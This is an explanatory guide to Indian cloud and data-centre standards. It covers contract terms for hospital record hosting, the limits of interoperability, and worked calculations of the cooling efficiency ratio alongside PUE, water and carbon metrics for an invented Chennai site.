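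> (1) Cloud computing terms have the meanings in IS/ISO/IEC 22123-1 : 2023 and IS/ISO/IEC 22123-2 : 2023. A later edition applies only if both parties agree in writing. (2) Hospital staff shall be able to open and save patient records during at least 99.9% of the minutes in each calendar month. The Provider shall test this every minute from outside its own network, count planned maintenance as downtime and report the result without rounding. For each month below 99.9%, the Provider shall refund 10% of the monthly fee. (3) The Provider shall keep all patient data, including backups and logs, in India, and shall name every site and subcontractor that holds it. (4) Within seven days of a request, the Provider shall deliver all patient records in HL7 FHIR R4 format, with attached documents as PDF files and the change history as a CSV file. (5) The Provider shall keep the service running at the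 same price for 90 days after this agreement ends. It shall delete its copies within 30 days after the Customer confirms that the final export is complete.

FHIR, the format in point 4, is a widely used standard for exchanging health records. The contract with the storage company would need similar terms, but the export format would be DICOM, which is the usual one for medical images.

A 30-day month has 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes. Availability of 99.9% allows downtime of 0.1% of that, or 43.2 minutes. Availability of 99.99% allows 4.32 minutes, which one slow restart could use up.

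| Availability | Downtime allowed in a 30-day month | Downtime allowed in a 365-day year |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 53 minutes |

The measuring period therefore matters as much as the percentage. If the records were unavailable for one eight-hour shift and at no other time that year, the company would still meet a yearly target of 99.9%. It would fall well short of the same target measured monthly, with 98.9% availability for that month.

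If the record and the scan come from different providers, a surgeon who needs both can't work when either service is down. If each provider just meets 99.9% availability and their outages never overlap, she loses 86.4 minutes in the month, although neither has broken its contract. To keep the combined loss to 43.2 minutes, the group would have to ask each provider for 99.95%.

The words "without rounding" are there because the Bureau's draft foreword to Part 2 includes a stock rule that a measured result should be rounded to as many places as the specified value. An hour of downtime in a 30-day month gives an availability of 99.86%, which rounds up to 99.9%. A provider that relied on the rule would have a weak case, since it covers the standard's requirements and not the contract's, but including the words does no harm.

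Buyers who want more measurable terms can consult the IS/ISO/IEC 19086 series on service level agreements, the parts of a contract that set the quality of a service. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) *Study of the cloud services ecosystem and map against existing standards*, the series has four parts, covering concepts, a model for metrics, core conformance requirements, and security and personal data protection. BIS lists the series among 11 Indian cloud standards on the service side, separately from LITD 31's three.

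Public buyers already write some of these terms. One cloud tender on GeM, the Indian government's online marketplace, has separate sections on disaster recovery, backup and exit management. Public buyers also have to check whether MeitY has approved the provider, but approval would not set the hospital's export format or exit period.

### Whether common definitions make data exchange seamless

Some accounts of the February notification credit the cloud standard with much more than clearer contracts. *India Notifies Cloud, Data Centre and AI Ethics Standards* (2026), from the exam-coaching company Dhyeya IAS, describes common definitions and technical benchmarks as "ensuring interoperability and quality across providers".

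Interoperability means that different systems can work together, and portability means that a customer can move its data or applications from one system to another. ITU's *Cloud computing*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency, calls interoperability a parallel process and portability a serial one. In the hospitals, a doctor needs interoperability to see a scan beside the patient's record. The hospital group depends on portability when it replaces the records company.

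Common definitions help with both, but only during negotiation. If the storage company promises "portability", the two sides can look the word up and find out early that they expected different things. Even if they then agree on every definition, they could still be unable to exchange records. One system may identify patients by hospital number and the other by a national health number. One may store a penicillin allergy as a code and the other as a sentence in the doctor's notes. To exchange records, the systems need a common data format, the same medical codes and compatible interfaces, and each company has to let the other connect.

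Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their interfaces different, which a shared vocabulary doesn't remove. *Efficient Middleware for the Portability of PaaS Services Consuming Applications* (2022) attributes lock-in, where a customer can't easily leave its provider, to proprietary and non-standard interfaces.

ISO and IEC have a standard on cloud interoperability and portability, ISO/IEC 19941, but India had not adopted it by July 2024. At the end of that year, the committee's agenda showed that MeitY had given multi-cloud interoperability and portability high priority and named 19941 as the relevant international text. A year later, LITD 31 had no draft of it. ISO and IEC are now revising it. Adoption might not change much for the hospitals because, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 19941*, it too works by establishing common terminology and concepts, which "helps to achieve"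 interoperability. The February standard also helps to achieve interoperability but does not ensure it.

Indian specialists have known about the gap for years. A 2019 presentation published by SNIA, a data storage industry association, concluded that no interoperability standard at the time met the need, although proprietary solutions existed. In September 2020 TSDSI, an Indian telecommunications standards body, and the Cloud Computing Innovation Council of India finished the first phase of a joint study. They compared the needs of smart cities, telecom companies and other users with existing cloud standards and also found gaps.

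The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) then paid for tests. Its terms of reference, *Use-case testing for Cloud interoperability and portability*, required at least 20 use cases each for interoperability and portability, visits to two large, two medium and two small cloud companies, and feedback from at least ten users. The researcher had to report the result of each test and identify what most needed a standard. BIS gave Mohit Kumar of the National Institute of Technology in Jalandhar four months to complete the project. He submitted a mid-term report, the committee extended the deadline to 30 November 2024, and the agenda for 13 December listed a presentation of his work. BIS does not appear to have published the results, so it isn't known how many of the tests succeeded.

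The hospital group can run its own small test before it signs. It could ask the records company to export the records of 200 invented patients. The group could then load the file into a competitor's system and have a doctor compare the allergies, medicines and dates with the originals. If half the allergies are missing, the group can still demand a better export or choose another supplier.

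## How to measure cooling efficiency

An operator calculates the cooling efficiency ratio (CER) under IS/ISO/IEC 30134-7 : 2023 by dividing heat by electricity. Most of the work is deciding which heat and which electricity to count, and a mistake there can change the result more than new chillers would.

ISO sells the 16-page international edition for 100 Swiss francs (ISO, 2023). Free previews show the main clauses but not the text of Annex D, which has the rules for shorter periods and for parts of a cooling system. Only the annex's headings are public, in a draft that ISO (2023) marked for review and comment. Anyone who wants to put one of these variants into a contract should buy the full text first.

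### Where the heat comes from and where it goes

Almost all the electricity a server uses becomes heat. Current warms the transistors and wires it passes through, and the air moved by the fans warms the room as it slows down. A negligible amount of energy leaves the building as signals in network cables. Bitkom's *Kälte- und Klimatechnik in Rechenzentrums-Infrastrukturen* (2025), a guide from the German digital industry association, therefore assumes a 1:1 ratio between the power that servers draw and the heat they give off, so a server that draws 500 watts heats the room as much as a 500-watt electric heater.

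In a typical air-cooled site, fans inside the servers push air over the chips. Larger fans in room units then blow the warm air across pipes of cold water. Pumps take the warmed water to a chiller, which uses a compressor, as a refrigerator does, to move the heat into a second loop. The second loop runs to a cooling tower, often on the roof, where the heat escapes into the outside air. In cold weather the site may be able to bypass the compressor and use the outside air instead, which engineers call free cooling.

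A cooling system only moves heat, so one unit of electricity can remove several units of heat, and the CER is normally well above 1.

### The ratio

ISO (2023) gives the formula as:

> CER = heat removed (kWh) ÷ electricity used for cooling (kWh)

Both figures must cover the same 12 months. Take an invented data centre in Chennai whose cooling system removes 41,000 MWh of heat in a year and uses 10,250 MWh of electricity. Its CER is 41,000 ÷ 10,250 = 4.0. (One MWh is 1,000 kWh, so the ratio is the same in either unit.)

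The CER describes the whole cooling system in real operation, whereas the coefficient of performance (COP) or energy efficiency ratio (EER) that manufacturers quote describes one machine under fixed test conditions. If the chillers in Chennai use 6,150 of the 10,250 MWh, their supplier could truthfully quote a ratio of 6.7 for the chillers alone, while the site as a whole achieves 4.0. The names can also be confusing, because an older document in a related series, ISO/IEC TS 22237-7:2018, uses "EER" for the formula now called the CER.

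### Drawing the boundary and listing the loads

The operator should begin with a plan of the site and mark what belongs to the data centre. The next job is to list everything that uses electricity to move heat out of that area. ISO requires the operator to measure "all components of the cooling infrastructure". In the Chennai example the list looks like this:

| Cooling load | Electricity in a year (MWh) |
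|---|---|
| Chillers | 6,150 |
| Pumps | 1,230 |
| Fans in the room units | 2,050 |
| Cooling towers | 820 |
| Total | 10,250 |

HPC.NRW's *Leistungskennzahlen im Rechenzentrum*, a guide from a German university computing network, has a similar list and adds the air units in technical rooms, which are easy to forget. These units remove the heat that batteries and transformers give off.

Three kinds of site need extra care at this stage.

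**Shared buildings.** If one cooling plant serves a data centre and offices, only the data centre's share of the electricity counts. Suppose the plant removes 9,000 MWh of heat from the data centre and 3,000 MWh from the offices, and uses 4,000 MWh of electricity. Splitting the electricity in proportion to heat assigns 3,000 MWh to the data centre, for a CER of 3.0. This method is simple but slightly overstates the data centre's electricity use, because offices need most of their cooling on hot afternoons, when chillers use the most electricity per unit of heat removed. Splitting the electricity month by month, or hour by hour if the meters allow it, is more accurate.

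Some sites reuse their waste heat by sending it to nearby rooms. Cooling electricity includes the power used by the pumps that take heat away from the servers, but not by the pumps that distribute it around the building.

The standard does not apply to cooling systems that aren't powered by electricity. Its example is the absorption chiller, which uses heat, often from burning gas, instead of a compressor. If the Chennai site replaced its electric chillers with these, its cooling electricity would fall to 4,100 MWh and the formula would give 10.0, however much gas the site burned. The exclusion prevents this misleading score. A site with both electric and non-electric cooling should not publish one CER for the whole plant.

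Chilled water from a district plant raises a similar problem, since somebody else pays for the compressor's electricity. A sensible approach, suggested by the rule for shared buildings, is to ask the supplier how much electricity it used to supply the water and count that. An operator who counts only the electricity for its own pumps will make its cooling look much more efficient than it is.

### Metering the electricity

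The meters have to record energy in kWh, not power in kW. A power reading covers only one moment, so an operator who multiplied a reading from a mild morning by the 8,760 hours in a year would badly underestimate the chillers' annual energy use. ISO refers to the IEC 62052 and IEC 62053 series of standards for the meters.

On the computing side, HPC.NRW recommends meters at several levels, both before and after equipment such as the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which keeps the servers running through a power cut. The difference between the two readings is the energy the UPS turns into heat. Many racks also have power strips that measure each plug separately, so if a rack contains something that isn't a computer, such as a door with built-in cooling, the operator can subtract its energy use from the IT total and add it to the cooling total.

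The standard does not specify how often to read the meters. An operator who reads them every month can calculate a new CER each month for the preceding 12 months. The standard recommends, but does not require, meters that can be read remotely and that store past readings. Without them, a single missed visit can result in heat and electricity measurements that cover different periods.

### Finding the heat figure

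An operator can find the heat from the electricity that went in or from the water that came out.

The electrical route works because nearly all the electricity becomes heat. The operator adds the energy used by the IT equipment to the losses in the UPS, transformers, cables and lighting. If the Chennai servers and network equipment use 38,000 MWh and the losses are 3,000 MWh, the heat is 41,000 MWh. This method needs no equipment in the pipes, but it leaves out heat from other sources, such as the sun on the roof, which the cooling system must also remove.

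The water route measures the heat directly. Warming one cubic metre of water by 1 °C takes about 1.16 kWh, so:

> heat (kWh) = 1.16 × volume of water (m³) × temperature difference (°C)

Suppose 672 m³ of water flows through the Chennai cooling system every hour, leaving the chiller at 14 °C and returning at 20 °C. The system removes 1.16 × 672 × 6, or about 4,680 kWh of heat an hour. Over a year (8,760 hours), this comes to roughly 41,000 MWh. In practice, flow and temperature vary, so a heat meter repeats this calculation continuously and adds up the results.

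The temperature sensors need to be accurate. If the temperature difference is 6 °C, an error of 0.3 °C is 5%, which can turn a CER of 4.0 into 4.2. Antifreeze causes another error. A mixture of water and glycol carries less heat per litre than pure water, so a meter set for pure water will report too much heat. This is why ISO requires the operator to measure the coolant's heat capacity as well as its volume. The same sentence does not mention the temperature difference, which is also needed to calculate the heat. If the site has redundant pipes, the operator must measure all of them. If it cools by blowing outside air through the rooms, the operator also has to measure humidity and anything else that affects how much heat the air can hold.

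The standard is not fully clear on how an operator must determine the heat. Its definition bases the heat figure on electricity use, but its measurement clause requires readings from the coolant. An auditor could reasonably insist on the coolant readings, so an operator with only electrical meters should describe its method and not claim conformity. It is best to have both kinds of meter. If the water meter shows 30% less heat than the electricity meters, the water metering probably leaves out a pipe.

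### Whether to count heat from the cooling fans

The fans in the room units use 2,050 MWh of electricity a year. That electricity becomes heat in the air being cooled, and the chilled water has to carry it away. Should the operator count the 2,050 MWh as cooling electricity, as heat removed, or as both?

The electricity used by room-unit fans counts as cooling electricity because the fans are part of the cooling infrastructure. It is less clear whether it also belongs in the heat figure. ISO's definition of energy loss includes room-unit fans and pumps among the causes, which would put them in that figure. But the formula for the site's total energy adds IT equipment, losses and cooling as three separate amounts, so including the fans in both losses and cooling would count them twice. The fuller description of losses next to that formula mentions the UPS, energy storage, transformers, cables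 and lighting, but not fans.

For the electrical route, it is therefore most consistent to count the fans once, as cooling electricity, which gives a CER of 41,000 ÷ 10,250 = 4.0. A water meter can't separate out the fans' heat because it is already in the water. The meter would show up to 43,050 MWh, for a CER of up to 4.2. Both results are defensible under the standard, so two identical sites could publish different figures. The parties to a contract should pick one method and keep to it.

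Leaving the fans out of the cooling electricity is indefensible. The Chennai site would then report 41,000 ÷ 8,200 = 5.0, which would look like a 25% improvement even though the building hadn't changed. With a water meter the error would be larger, at 43,050 ÷ 8,200, or about 5.3.

### Reporting the result

A reported CER needs the name of the data centre, the value and the last day of the measuring period. The sample in the standard is "DC X: CER (2018-12-31) = 3,5", which means that the site had a CER of 3.5 in the year 2018. If the Chennai site measured from April 2025 to March 2026, it would write:

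> DC Chennai 1: CER (2026-03-31) = 4.0

One decimal place is normally enough. More are acceptable if the meters are accurate enough to justify them, but they often won't be because of the sensor errors described above.

If the operator publishes the figure, it must also give a contact, the location, and whether the cooling system is dedicated to the data centre or shared. More information has to be available on request:

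- the start and end dates of the measurement
- the energy used by the IT equipment
- the size of the computer, telecom and control rooms
- the minimum, maximum and average outdoor temperature, with humidity and altitude
- the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which compares its total energy with its IT energy, and the category of that measurement

A customer should ask for all of this. The customer can use the IT energy to roughly check the heat figure, and the weather data helps explain a high or low result. ISO also recommends stating whether the site uses free cooling or water, since evaporating water can save electricity.

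The CER is more sensitive than the PUE to changes in the cooling system, so it is more useful to the engineers who run that system. If the Chennai site cut its cooling electricity by a fifth, its CER would rise from 4.0 to 5.0, while its PUE would fall only from 1.35 to 1.29.

### Interim CER, CPR and CEF

The CER is measured over a year, which is too long for an operator who wants to check the effect of a new pump. The standard also has an interim CER (iCER), which uses the same division over a week or a month. Because cooling is harder in hot weather, ISO suggests plotting the iCER against outdoor temperature, and against humidity if that matters at the site.

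Suppose the Chennai site has an iCER of 3.4 in a May week that averages 33 °C. It installs better fans in September, and its iCER is 4.5 in a December week that averages 25 °C. In the next 33 °C week, the iCER is 3.6. The fans therefore improved the ratio by about 0.2, and the rest of December's improvement came from the cooler weather.

The cooling performance ratio (CPR) is the heat load at one moment divided by the electrical power the cooling system is drawing at that moment, both in kW. If a site is removing 4,800 kW of heat on a May afternoon and its cooling system is drawing 1,600 kW, the CPR is 3.0. The draft of Annex D has a heading on using the CPR in capacity management. An operator could use it, for example, to estimate how much more power the cooling would need on the hottest day if servers were added. The reporting clause lets an organisation state a CPR in place of a CER, so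 a reader who sees a surprisingly high figure can check the label to see whether it is a CPR, which could come from one cool night.

The third variant is the cooling efficiency factor (CEF). The public clauses name it without giving its formula, but the symbols and headings suggest that it is the inverse of the CER, or electricity used per unit of heat. This form would be useful because the figures for each part of the cooling system can be added together. In Chennai, each MWh of heat takes 0.15 MWh of electricity for the chillers, 0.03 for the pumps, 0.05 for the room fans and 0.02 for the towers. The total is 0.25, and 1 ÷ 0.25 gives the CER of 4.0. The draft also has a heading for a "partial CEF", which would presumably be one of those four numbers. An engineer can see from them that the chillers are the best place to look for savings.

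An operator can also use the CER to divide a site's cooling electricity among its rooms. If the site has a CER of 4.0, a room that produces 6,000 MWh of heat is assigned 6,000 ÷ 4, or 1,500 MWh, of cooling electricity. This assumes that every room is equally easy to cool, so it assigns too little electricity to a badly arranged room and too much to the others.

### Common errors and their direction

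The following table shows the effect of some plausible mistakes at the Chennai site, each made separately, starting from the electrical figure for heat. The true value is 4.0.

| Mistake | Calculation (MWh) | Reported CER |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the room fans | 41,000 ÷ 8,200 | 5.0 (too high) |
| Metering only the chillers | 41,000 ÷ 6,150 | 6.7 (too high) |
| Measuring only the cooler six months | 20,500 ÷ 4,100 | 5.0 (too high) |
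| Putting the heat meter between chiller and tower | 47,150 ÷ 10,250 | 4.6 (too high) |
| Counting 2,000 MWh of UPS losses twice | 43,000 ÷ 10,250 | 4.2 (too high) |
| Including 1,000 MWh of office air conditioning | 41,000 ÷ 11,250 | 3.6 (too low) |
| Missing one of two equal water pipes | 20,500 ÷ 10,250 | 2.0 (too low) |

The heat meter between the chiller and the cooling tower gives too high a result because the water there also carries the compressor's heat, another 6,150 MWh. Measuring IT energy before the UPS and then adding the UPS losses counts those losses twice, because the reading already includes them.

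Most of these mistakes make cooling look more efficient than it is, because it's easier to overlook a cooling load than to count one that doesn't exist. An auditor should therefore start by walking round the site with the list of meters and looking for fans and pumps it doesn't cover.

Averaging the ratios for the two halves of the year is a related but less obvious error. In the hot half, the site removes the other 20,500 MWh of heat with 6,150 MWh of electricity, a ratio of 3.3. Averaging that with the cool half's 5.0 gives about 4.2. To get the correct annual ratio, the operator has to divide the year's total heat removed by the total electricity used to remove it.

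A correct CER can be misleading when a data centre is partly empty. A new site may take years to fill with customers, and HPC.NRW notes that its CER is at first lower than the building could achieve. Suppose the Chennai site is only a quarter full. Its heat falls to 10,250 MWh, but if the room fans run at a constant speed, they still use 2,050 MWh. The rest of the cooling electricity falls to a quarter, which is also 2,050 MWh. The CER is then 10,250 ÷ 4,100 = 2.5. The equipment hasn't changed, though it would be fair to ask the operator why the fans can't slow down.

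Climate has a similar effect. Chennai is hot all year, so its chillers rarely stop. If the same building stood in a cold city and free cooling saved half the chillers' electricity, it would use 7,175 MWh for cooling and have a CER of 5.7. The formula doesn't correct for climate, so a comparison between the two cities would mostly reflect the weather rather than how well each data centre is run. A fair comparison is with other sites in or near Chennai at a similar load, or with the same site in earlier years.

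### Liquid cooling and AI racks

Racks of AI chips can produce more heat than air can easily carry away. Liquid cooling brings coolant to the chip, usually through a metal plate on top of it. A litre of water carries roughly 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature, so a small flow of water can replace a much larger flow of air.

There is no good reason to exempt liquid cooling from the CER. The standard's stated purpose is to measure how efficiently a site controls the temperature of "spaces", but its definition of the CER covers the heat and electricity of "a cooling system", which can include one that cools chips. Many liquid-cooled racks still use air to cool their memory and power supplies, so the operator has to measure the heat in both the liquid loop and the room units and add the two.

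Liquid cooling also exposes a weakness in the ratio. The fans inside servers run on the servers' own power, so they count as IT energy and not as cooling. HPC.NRW points out that the CER therefore favours equipment with its cooling built in. The effect can be perverse. Suppose the Chennai site switches to liquid cooling and saves 2,500 MWh a year on server fans, but needs 400 MWh for new pumps. If the rest of the plant works as before, the figures change as follows:

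| | Air cooling | Liquid cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Heat (MWh) | 41,000 | 38,500 |
| Cooling electricity (MWh) | 10,250 | 10,025 |
| CER | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Total electricity (MWh) | 51,250 | 48,525 |

The site uses 5% less electricity, but its CER gets worse. In practice, the rest of the plant would probably run differently, because liquid cooling can often use warmer water, which needs less chilling. If that halved the chillers' electricity use, the CER would rise to about 5.4. An operator considering the change should therefore compare total electricity for the same computing work, and use the CER to check how well the new plant is running.

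If the new pumps sit inside the racks and draw power from the same strips as the servers, the IT meter will count their power as server power. In this example, the site would report 4.0 instead of the correct 3.8.

### What counts as a good result

The standard sets no limit or target, so a CER of 4.0 is neither a pass nor a fail. The European version, EN 50600-4-7, states in its introduction that the series does not specify limits or targets for any of its indicators (2020 edition from SIST, the Slovenian standards body). HPC.NRW, however, states that EN 50600-4-7 requires a CER above 9 for data centres that open in 2024 or later, with lower minimums for older ones, down to 6 for those that opened by the end of 2014.

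The numbers may come from the Blue Angel, a German ecolabel. *Making efficiency comparable*, an explainer from the cooling equipment maker Stulz, attributes similar thresholds to the label: above 8 for a data centre built today and above 5 for one that opened by the end of 2014. A company needs to meet them only if it wants the label.

The Chennai site would miss all of these thresholds, but that doesn't prove it is badly engineered, because the label is German and Chennai doesn't have Germany's cold winters. The thresholds are also conditions for a certificate, not measurements of what working data centres achieve, so they are a poor basis for a minimum in an Indian contract. A customer who wants a minimum would do better to ask several operators in the same city for a full year's CER, with the load and weather data, and set the figure from their answers. The contract should also specify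 how the heat figure is obtained, which cooling loads count and the lowest load at which the minimum applies. Otherwise an operator with a CER of 4.0 could meet a minimum of 5.0 by leaving its fans out of the calculation.

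## How to read cooling efficiency beside power, water and carbon figures

An operator can often improve its cooling efficiency ratio (CER) by evaporating more water, which the ratio alone would not reveal. The CER covers heat and electricity but leaves out water, carbon and everything a site does besides cooling. Other parts of the 30134 series cover most of these and were already on the Bureau of Indian Standards' December 2025 list. A buyer can therefore ask for a full set of figures under Indian Standards.

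### The other measures

All five ratios in the table normally cover a full year.

| Measure | Part | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | 2 | Total energy ÷ IT energy | Water, carbon, and whether the servers do useful work |
| Renewable energy factor (REF) | 3 | Renewable energy the site holds the rights to ÷ total energy | Whether that energy was available when the site needed it |
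| Energy reuse factor (ERF) | 6 | Energy reused outside the data centre ÷ total energy | Whether the reused heat replaced any fuel |
| Carbon usage effectiveness (CUE) | 8 | CO2 from the site's energy (kg) ÷ IT energy (kWh) | Carbon from making the servers and the building |
| Water usage effectiveness (WUE) | 9 | Water used at the site (litres) ÷ IT energy (kWh) | Where the water came from, and water used at power stations |

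Lower values are better for PUE, CUE and WUE, and higher values are better for the others. A site that sends waste heat to a neighbouring laundry gets a higher ERF, but it can't subtract that heat from its PUE.

Part 4 compares the servers' computing capacity with the power they draw, and Part 5 measures how busy their processors are. Both figures are worth asking for because a building full of idle servers can have an excellent PUE.

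The PUE has three categories, which depend on where the operator meters the IT energy. In the basic category, the operator meters it at the output of the UPS, and in the most precise one, at the point where power enters the IT equipment. Metering at the UPS counts cable losses as IT energy, which makes the PUE look better. The edition of the PUE standard also matters. India's dates from 2016, and a vote on a draft revision of the international text was due in January 2025, according to a committee paper from the Bureau of Indian Standards.

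### The Chennai site with and without water

Suppose the invented data centre in Chennai has added some servers and moved its transformers outdoors, where they need no chilled water. Its IT equipment now uses 40,000 MWh a year. Cooling still takes 10,250 MWh to remove 41,000 MWh of heat, so the CER is still 4.0. Power losses, lighting and offices use another 2,750 MWh. The total is 53,000 MWh, so the PUE is 53,000 ÷ 40,000 = 1.325.

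Suppose also that the site's cooling towers have so far been dry, which means that fans blow air over sealed pipes. The operator now replaces them with towers that evaporate water, and the CER doubles to 8. (In humid Chennai that would be a remarkable result, since water evaporates less readily there than in a dry city.)

| | Dry towers | Evaporative towers |
|---|---|---|
| CER | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Cooling electricity (MWh) | 10,250 | 5,125 |
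| Total electricity (MWh) | 53,000 | 47,875 |
| PUE | 1.325 | 1.20 |
| Water for cooling (million litres) | 0 | 60 |
| WUE (litres per kWh) | 0 | 1.5 |
| CO2 from grid electricity (tonnes) | 38,500 | 34,800 |
| CUE (kg per kWh) | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The amount of water is realistic. Evaporating one litre removes roughly 0.67 kWh of heat, so 60 million litres can remove about 40,000 MWh, which is nearly all the heat from the servers. A real tower would need more, because the operator also has to use water to flush out the salts that evaporation leaves behind.

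Although the CER doubles, total electricity falls by less than 10%. The link between the two ratios is:

> PUE = 1 + (heat ÷ CER + other energy) ÷ IT energy

At a CER of 4, cooling adds 0.256 to the PUE, and at a CER of 8 it adds 0.128. Doubling the CER again, to 16, would lower the PUE by only another 0.064. An operator with a high CER may therefore save more energy by reducing its power losses or switching off unused servers.

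The new towers use about 11.7 litres of water for each kWh they save (60 million ÷ 5.125 million). Whether this is a good trade depends on the place. At invented prices of 8 rupees per kWh and 100 rupees per 1,000 litres, the operator spends 1.2 rupees on water to save 8 rupees on electricity, so it would choose to use the water even in a city that runs short every summer.

Ritu Mathur of The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI), an Indian research organisation, said at the launch of a white paper in December 2026 that "a lower energy footprint does not automatically mean a lower water footprint". Das reports in *Cooling water demand in India's data centres to surge 139% by 2030* that the white paper recommends that planners assess water and energy together when they choose cooling systems and locations.

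### Which carbon factor to use

The CUE in the table is the PUE multiplied by the carbon intensity of the electricity. This shortcut works if all the site's energy comes from the grid. The Central Electricity Authority's *CO2 Baseline Database for the Indian Power Sector* (2024) puts the grid average for 2023–24 at 0.727 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, or 0.727 kg per kWh. With dry towers, the CUE is therefore 1.325 × 0.727 = 0.96.

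That factor is probably a little high by now. According to Carbon Brief's *India’s power-sector emissions flat for two years due to clean-energy surge* (2026), power-sector emissions did not grow between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. If the country generated more electricity with the same emissions, the average per kWh has fallen. Guidance from the National Stock Exchange (NSE) asks companies to use the latest applicable factor from the Authority and to disclose its source. An operator should look for a newer edition each year and recalculate the earlier CUE with the new factor. Otherwise, it may credit its own engineers with an improvement that came from cleaner grid electricity.

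The average factor is the right one for a site's yearly footprint, but it may understate the benefit of saving electricity. When demand falls, coal and gas stations usually cut their output first. The Central Electricity Authority publishes an "operating margin" factor for these stations, which is 0.962 tonnes of CO2 per MWh. The evaporative towers save about 3,700 tonnes of CO2 a year at the average factor and 4,900 tonnes at the operating margin. A company should not subtract savings calculated at the operating margin from a footprint calculated at the average factor.

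Renewable contracts can change the CUE far more than cooling does. If the Chennai site buys solar and wind power equal to 80% of its yearly use, its REF is 0.8. If it counts that power as carbon-free, its CUE with dry towers drops from 0.96 to 0.19. *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (Tripathi, Bagui and colleagues, 2026) reports that renewable developers think a share of about 80% is feasible with battery storage and wind and solar farms in different regions. But a site could reach the same annual REF with solar power alone, by buying a surplus at noon and running on coal at night. Some operators have promised to match their use with carbon-free power hour by hour, which is much harder and more informative.

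### Where the ratios mislead

**The PUE can get worse when servers become more efficient.** Suppose the Chennai site, with its dry towers, gets new servers that do the same work with 30,000 MWh. The heat falls to 31,000 MWh and, at a CER of 4, the cooling electricity falls to 7,750 MWh. The other 2,750 MWh stays the same. Total use falls by 24%, from 53,000 to 40,500 MWh, but the PUE rises from 1.325 to 1.35. A manager whose bonus depended on the PUE would have a reason to keep the old servers. The CUE and WUE can also get worse, because they too divide by IT energy.

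**A site with a WUE of zero still depends on water.** WUE counts only water used at the data centre, but most thermal power stations also use water for cooling. IEA's *Managing the water energy nexus is vital to India’s future* describes water as critical to electricity generation in India. Assuming, for illustration, that power stations use an average of 2 litres per kWh, generating the Chennai site's electricity uses 106 million litres a year when its towers are dry.

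Switching to evaporative towers would lower water use at power stations to 96 million litres but add 60 million at the site, for a total of 156 million. The dry towers therefore use less water overall, and would do so unless power stations used more than 11.7 litres per kWh. An operator that defends evaporative cooling by saying it saves water at power stations should have to show this calculation.

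**Annual averages can understate summer water use.** Many cooling systems stay dry for most of the year and spray water only in hot weather. If such a system used 12 million litres a year at the Chennai site, its annual WUE would be a modest 0.3, and it would average 33,000 litres a day. But if it used all that water in the 90 days before the monsoon, the city would have to supply 133,000 litres a day when its reservoirs were low.

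Electricity use has a similar peak. The dry-cooled site needs an average of 1,170 kW for cooling over the year. On the May afternoon in the earlier example, it needed 1,600 kW, over a third more, when air conditioners across Chennai were also running.

### What is known about Indian data centres

Good measurements are scarce. The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) commissioned a study of the country's data centres. Its brief for the researchers, *Terms of Reference for the R&D (Project 1- LITD 31)*, states that data centres were not using the 30134 standards, "as per the information available". The brief cites BIS guidelines from September 2023, so practice may have improved since.

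The best available evidence for the PUE is indirect. Das reports that cooling takes 30–40% of the electricity in data centres. If IT equipment used all the rest, the PUE would be 1.43 to 1.67 (1 ÷ 0.7 to 1 ÷ 0.6). If power losses and lighting took another 5%, it would be 1.54 to 1.82. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the 30–40% looks more like an industry rule of thumb than a survey result. In the dry-cooled Chennai example, cooling takes 19%, which would make the site rather efficient.

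The evidence on water use is contradictory. The table below converts four claims into litres per kWh, assuming every site runs at full capacity all year. Real sites run below full capacity, so the true ratios would be higher if the water totals are correct.

| Claim | Reported by | Litres per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| A 100 MW site in India uses as much water as a restaurant | Yotta, an Indian operator | Close to 0 |
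| A typical 100 MW site uses 2 million litres a day | Tripathi and colleagues, citing the IEA | 0.8 |
| Each MW needs 25.5 million litres a year | Uptime Institute, which sets data centre benchmarks | 2.9 |
| India's 1.5 GW of data centres use 150 billion litres a year | TERI and the pump maker Grundfos | 11.4 |

The last figure is hard to believe. The Chennai site removed almost all its heat by evaporating 1.5 litres per kWh, and 11.4 litres is more than seven times that. At the Uptime rate, 1.5 GW would need 38 billion litres a year. Adding the water used at power stations, at 2 litres per kWh and a PUE of 1.5, would raise the total to only about half of the 150 billion.

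The year attached to the figure also seems to vary by source. Tripathi and colleagues give 150 billion litres for 2024 and credit the market research company Mordor Intelligence. Business Standard's *Data centres turn to air cooling to ease India's water woes* (2026) gives the same number for 2025, and Das gives it for 2026.

Global comparisons add to the doubt. Das reports in *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030* that the consultancy Rystad Energy estimates the world's data centres used 222 billion litres in 2025. India has about 3% of the world's capacity and is unlikely to use two-thirds of the water. Google used 10.9 billion gallons, or about 41 billion litres, in all its data centres and offices worldwide in 2025.

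The operators' claims need checking too. Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, told Business Standard that the Indian industry does not use water-cooled chillers "at all". Yotta, CtrlS and Equinix say they use air-cooled chillers, which release heat on the roof without evaporating water. This may well be true of the large new sites, but Tripathi and colleagues, who interviewed or surveyed 24 operators, developers and experts, found that operators of sites under 5 MW rely mainly on municipal water for cooling. They also report that large coastal sites near Mumbai and Chennai use seawater.

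When a data centre claims "closed loop" cooling, readers also need to know how the heat leaves the building. Business Standard's *Govt assuages concerns over impact on water supplies amid data centre surge* (2026) reports a senior official's claim that closed loops, air cooling and liquid cooling at the chip bring daily water demand close to zero. The official is right if the heat leaves through a dry cooler. But if the sealed loop passes its heat to an evaporative tower outside, the site can use millions of litres. The same question applies to liquid cooling at the chip, because that liquid also has to release its heat somewhere.

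Air cooling uses little or no water but more electricity, especially in the tropics, as Tripathi and colleagues note. An operator that advertises a WUE near zero should therefore publish its CER and PUE beside it.

### What the government told Parliament in August 2026

In a written reply on data centre growth on 5 August 2026, Jitin Prasada, a minister of state in the IT ministry, told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that BIS had published standards on PUE, CUE, CER and WUE, according to News Arena India's *India’s data centre capacity up four times as AI demand surges* (2026). Indian Infrastructure's *Government promotes sustainable growth of data centres* reports a reply to the Rajya Sabha that lists the same four measures and attributes the standards to the BIS committee LITD 31.

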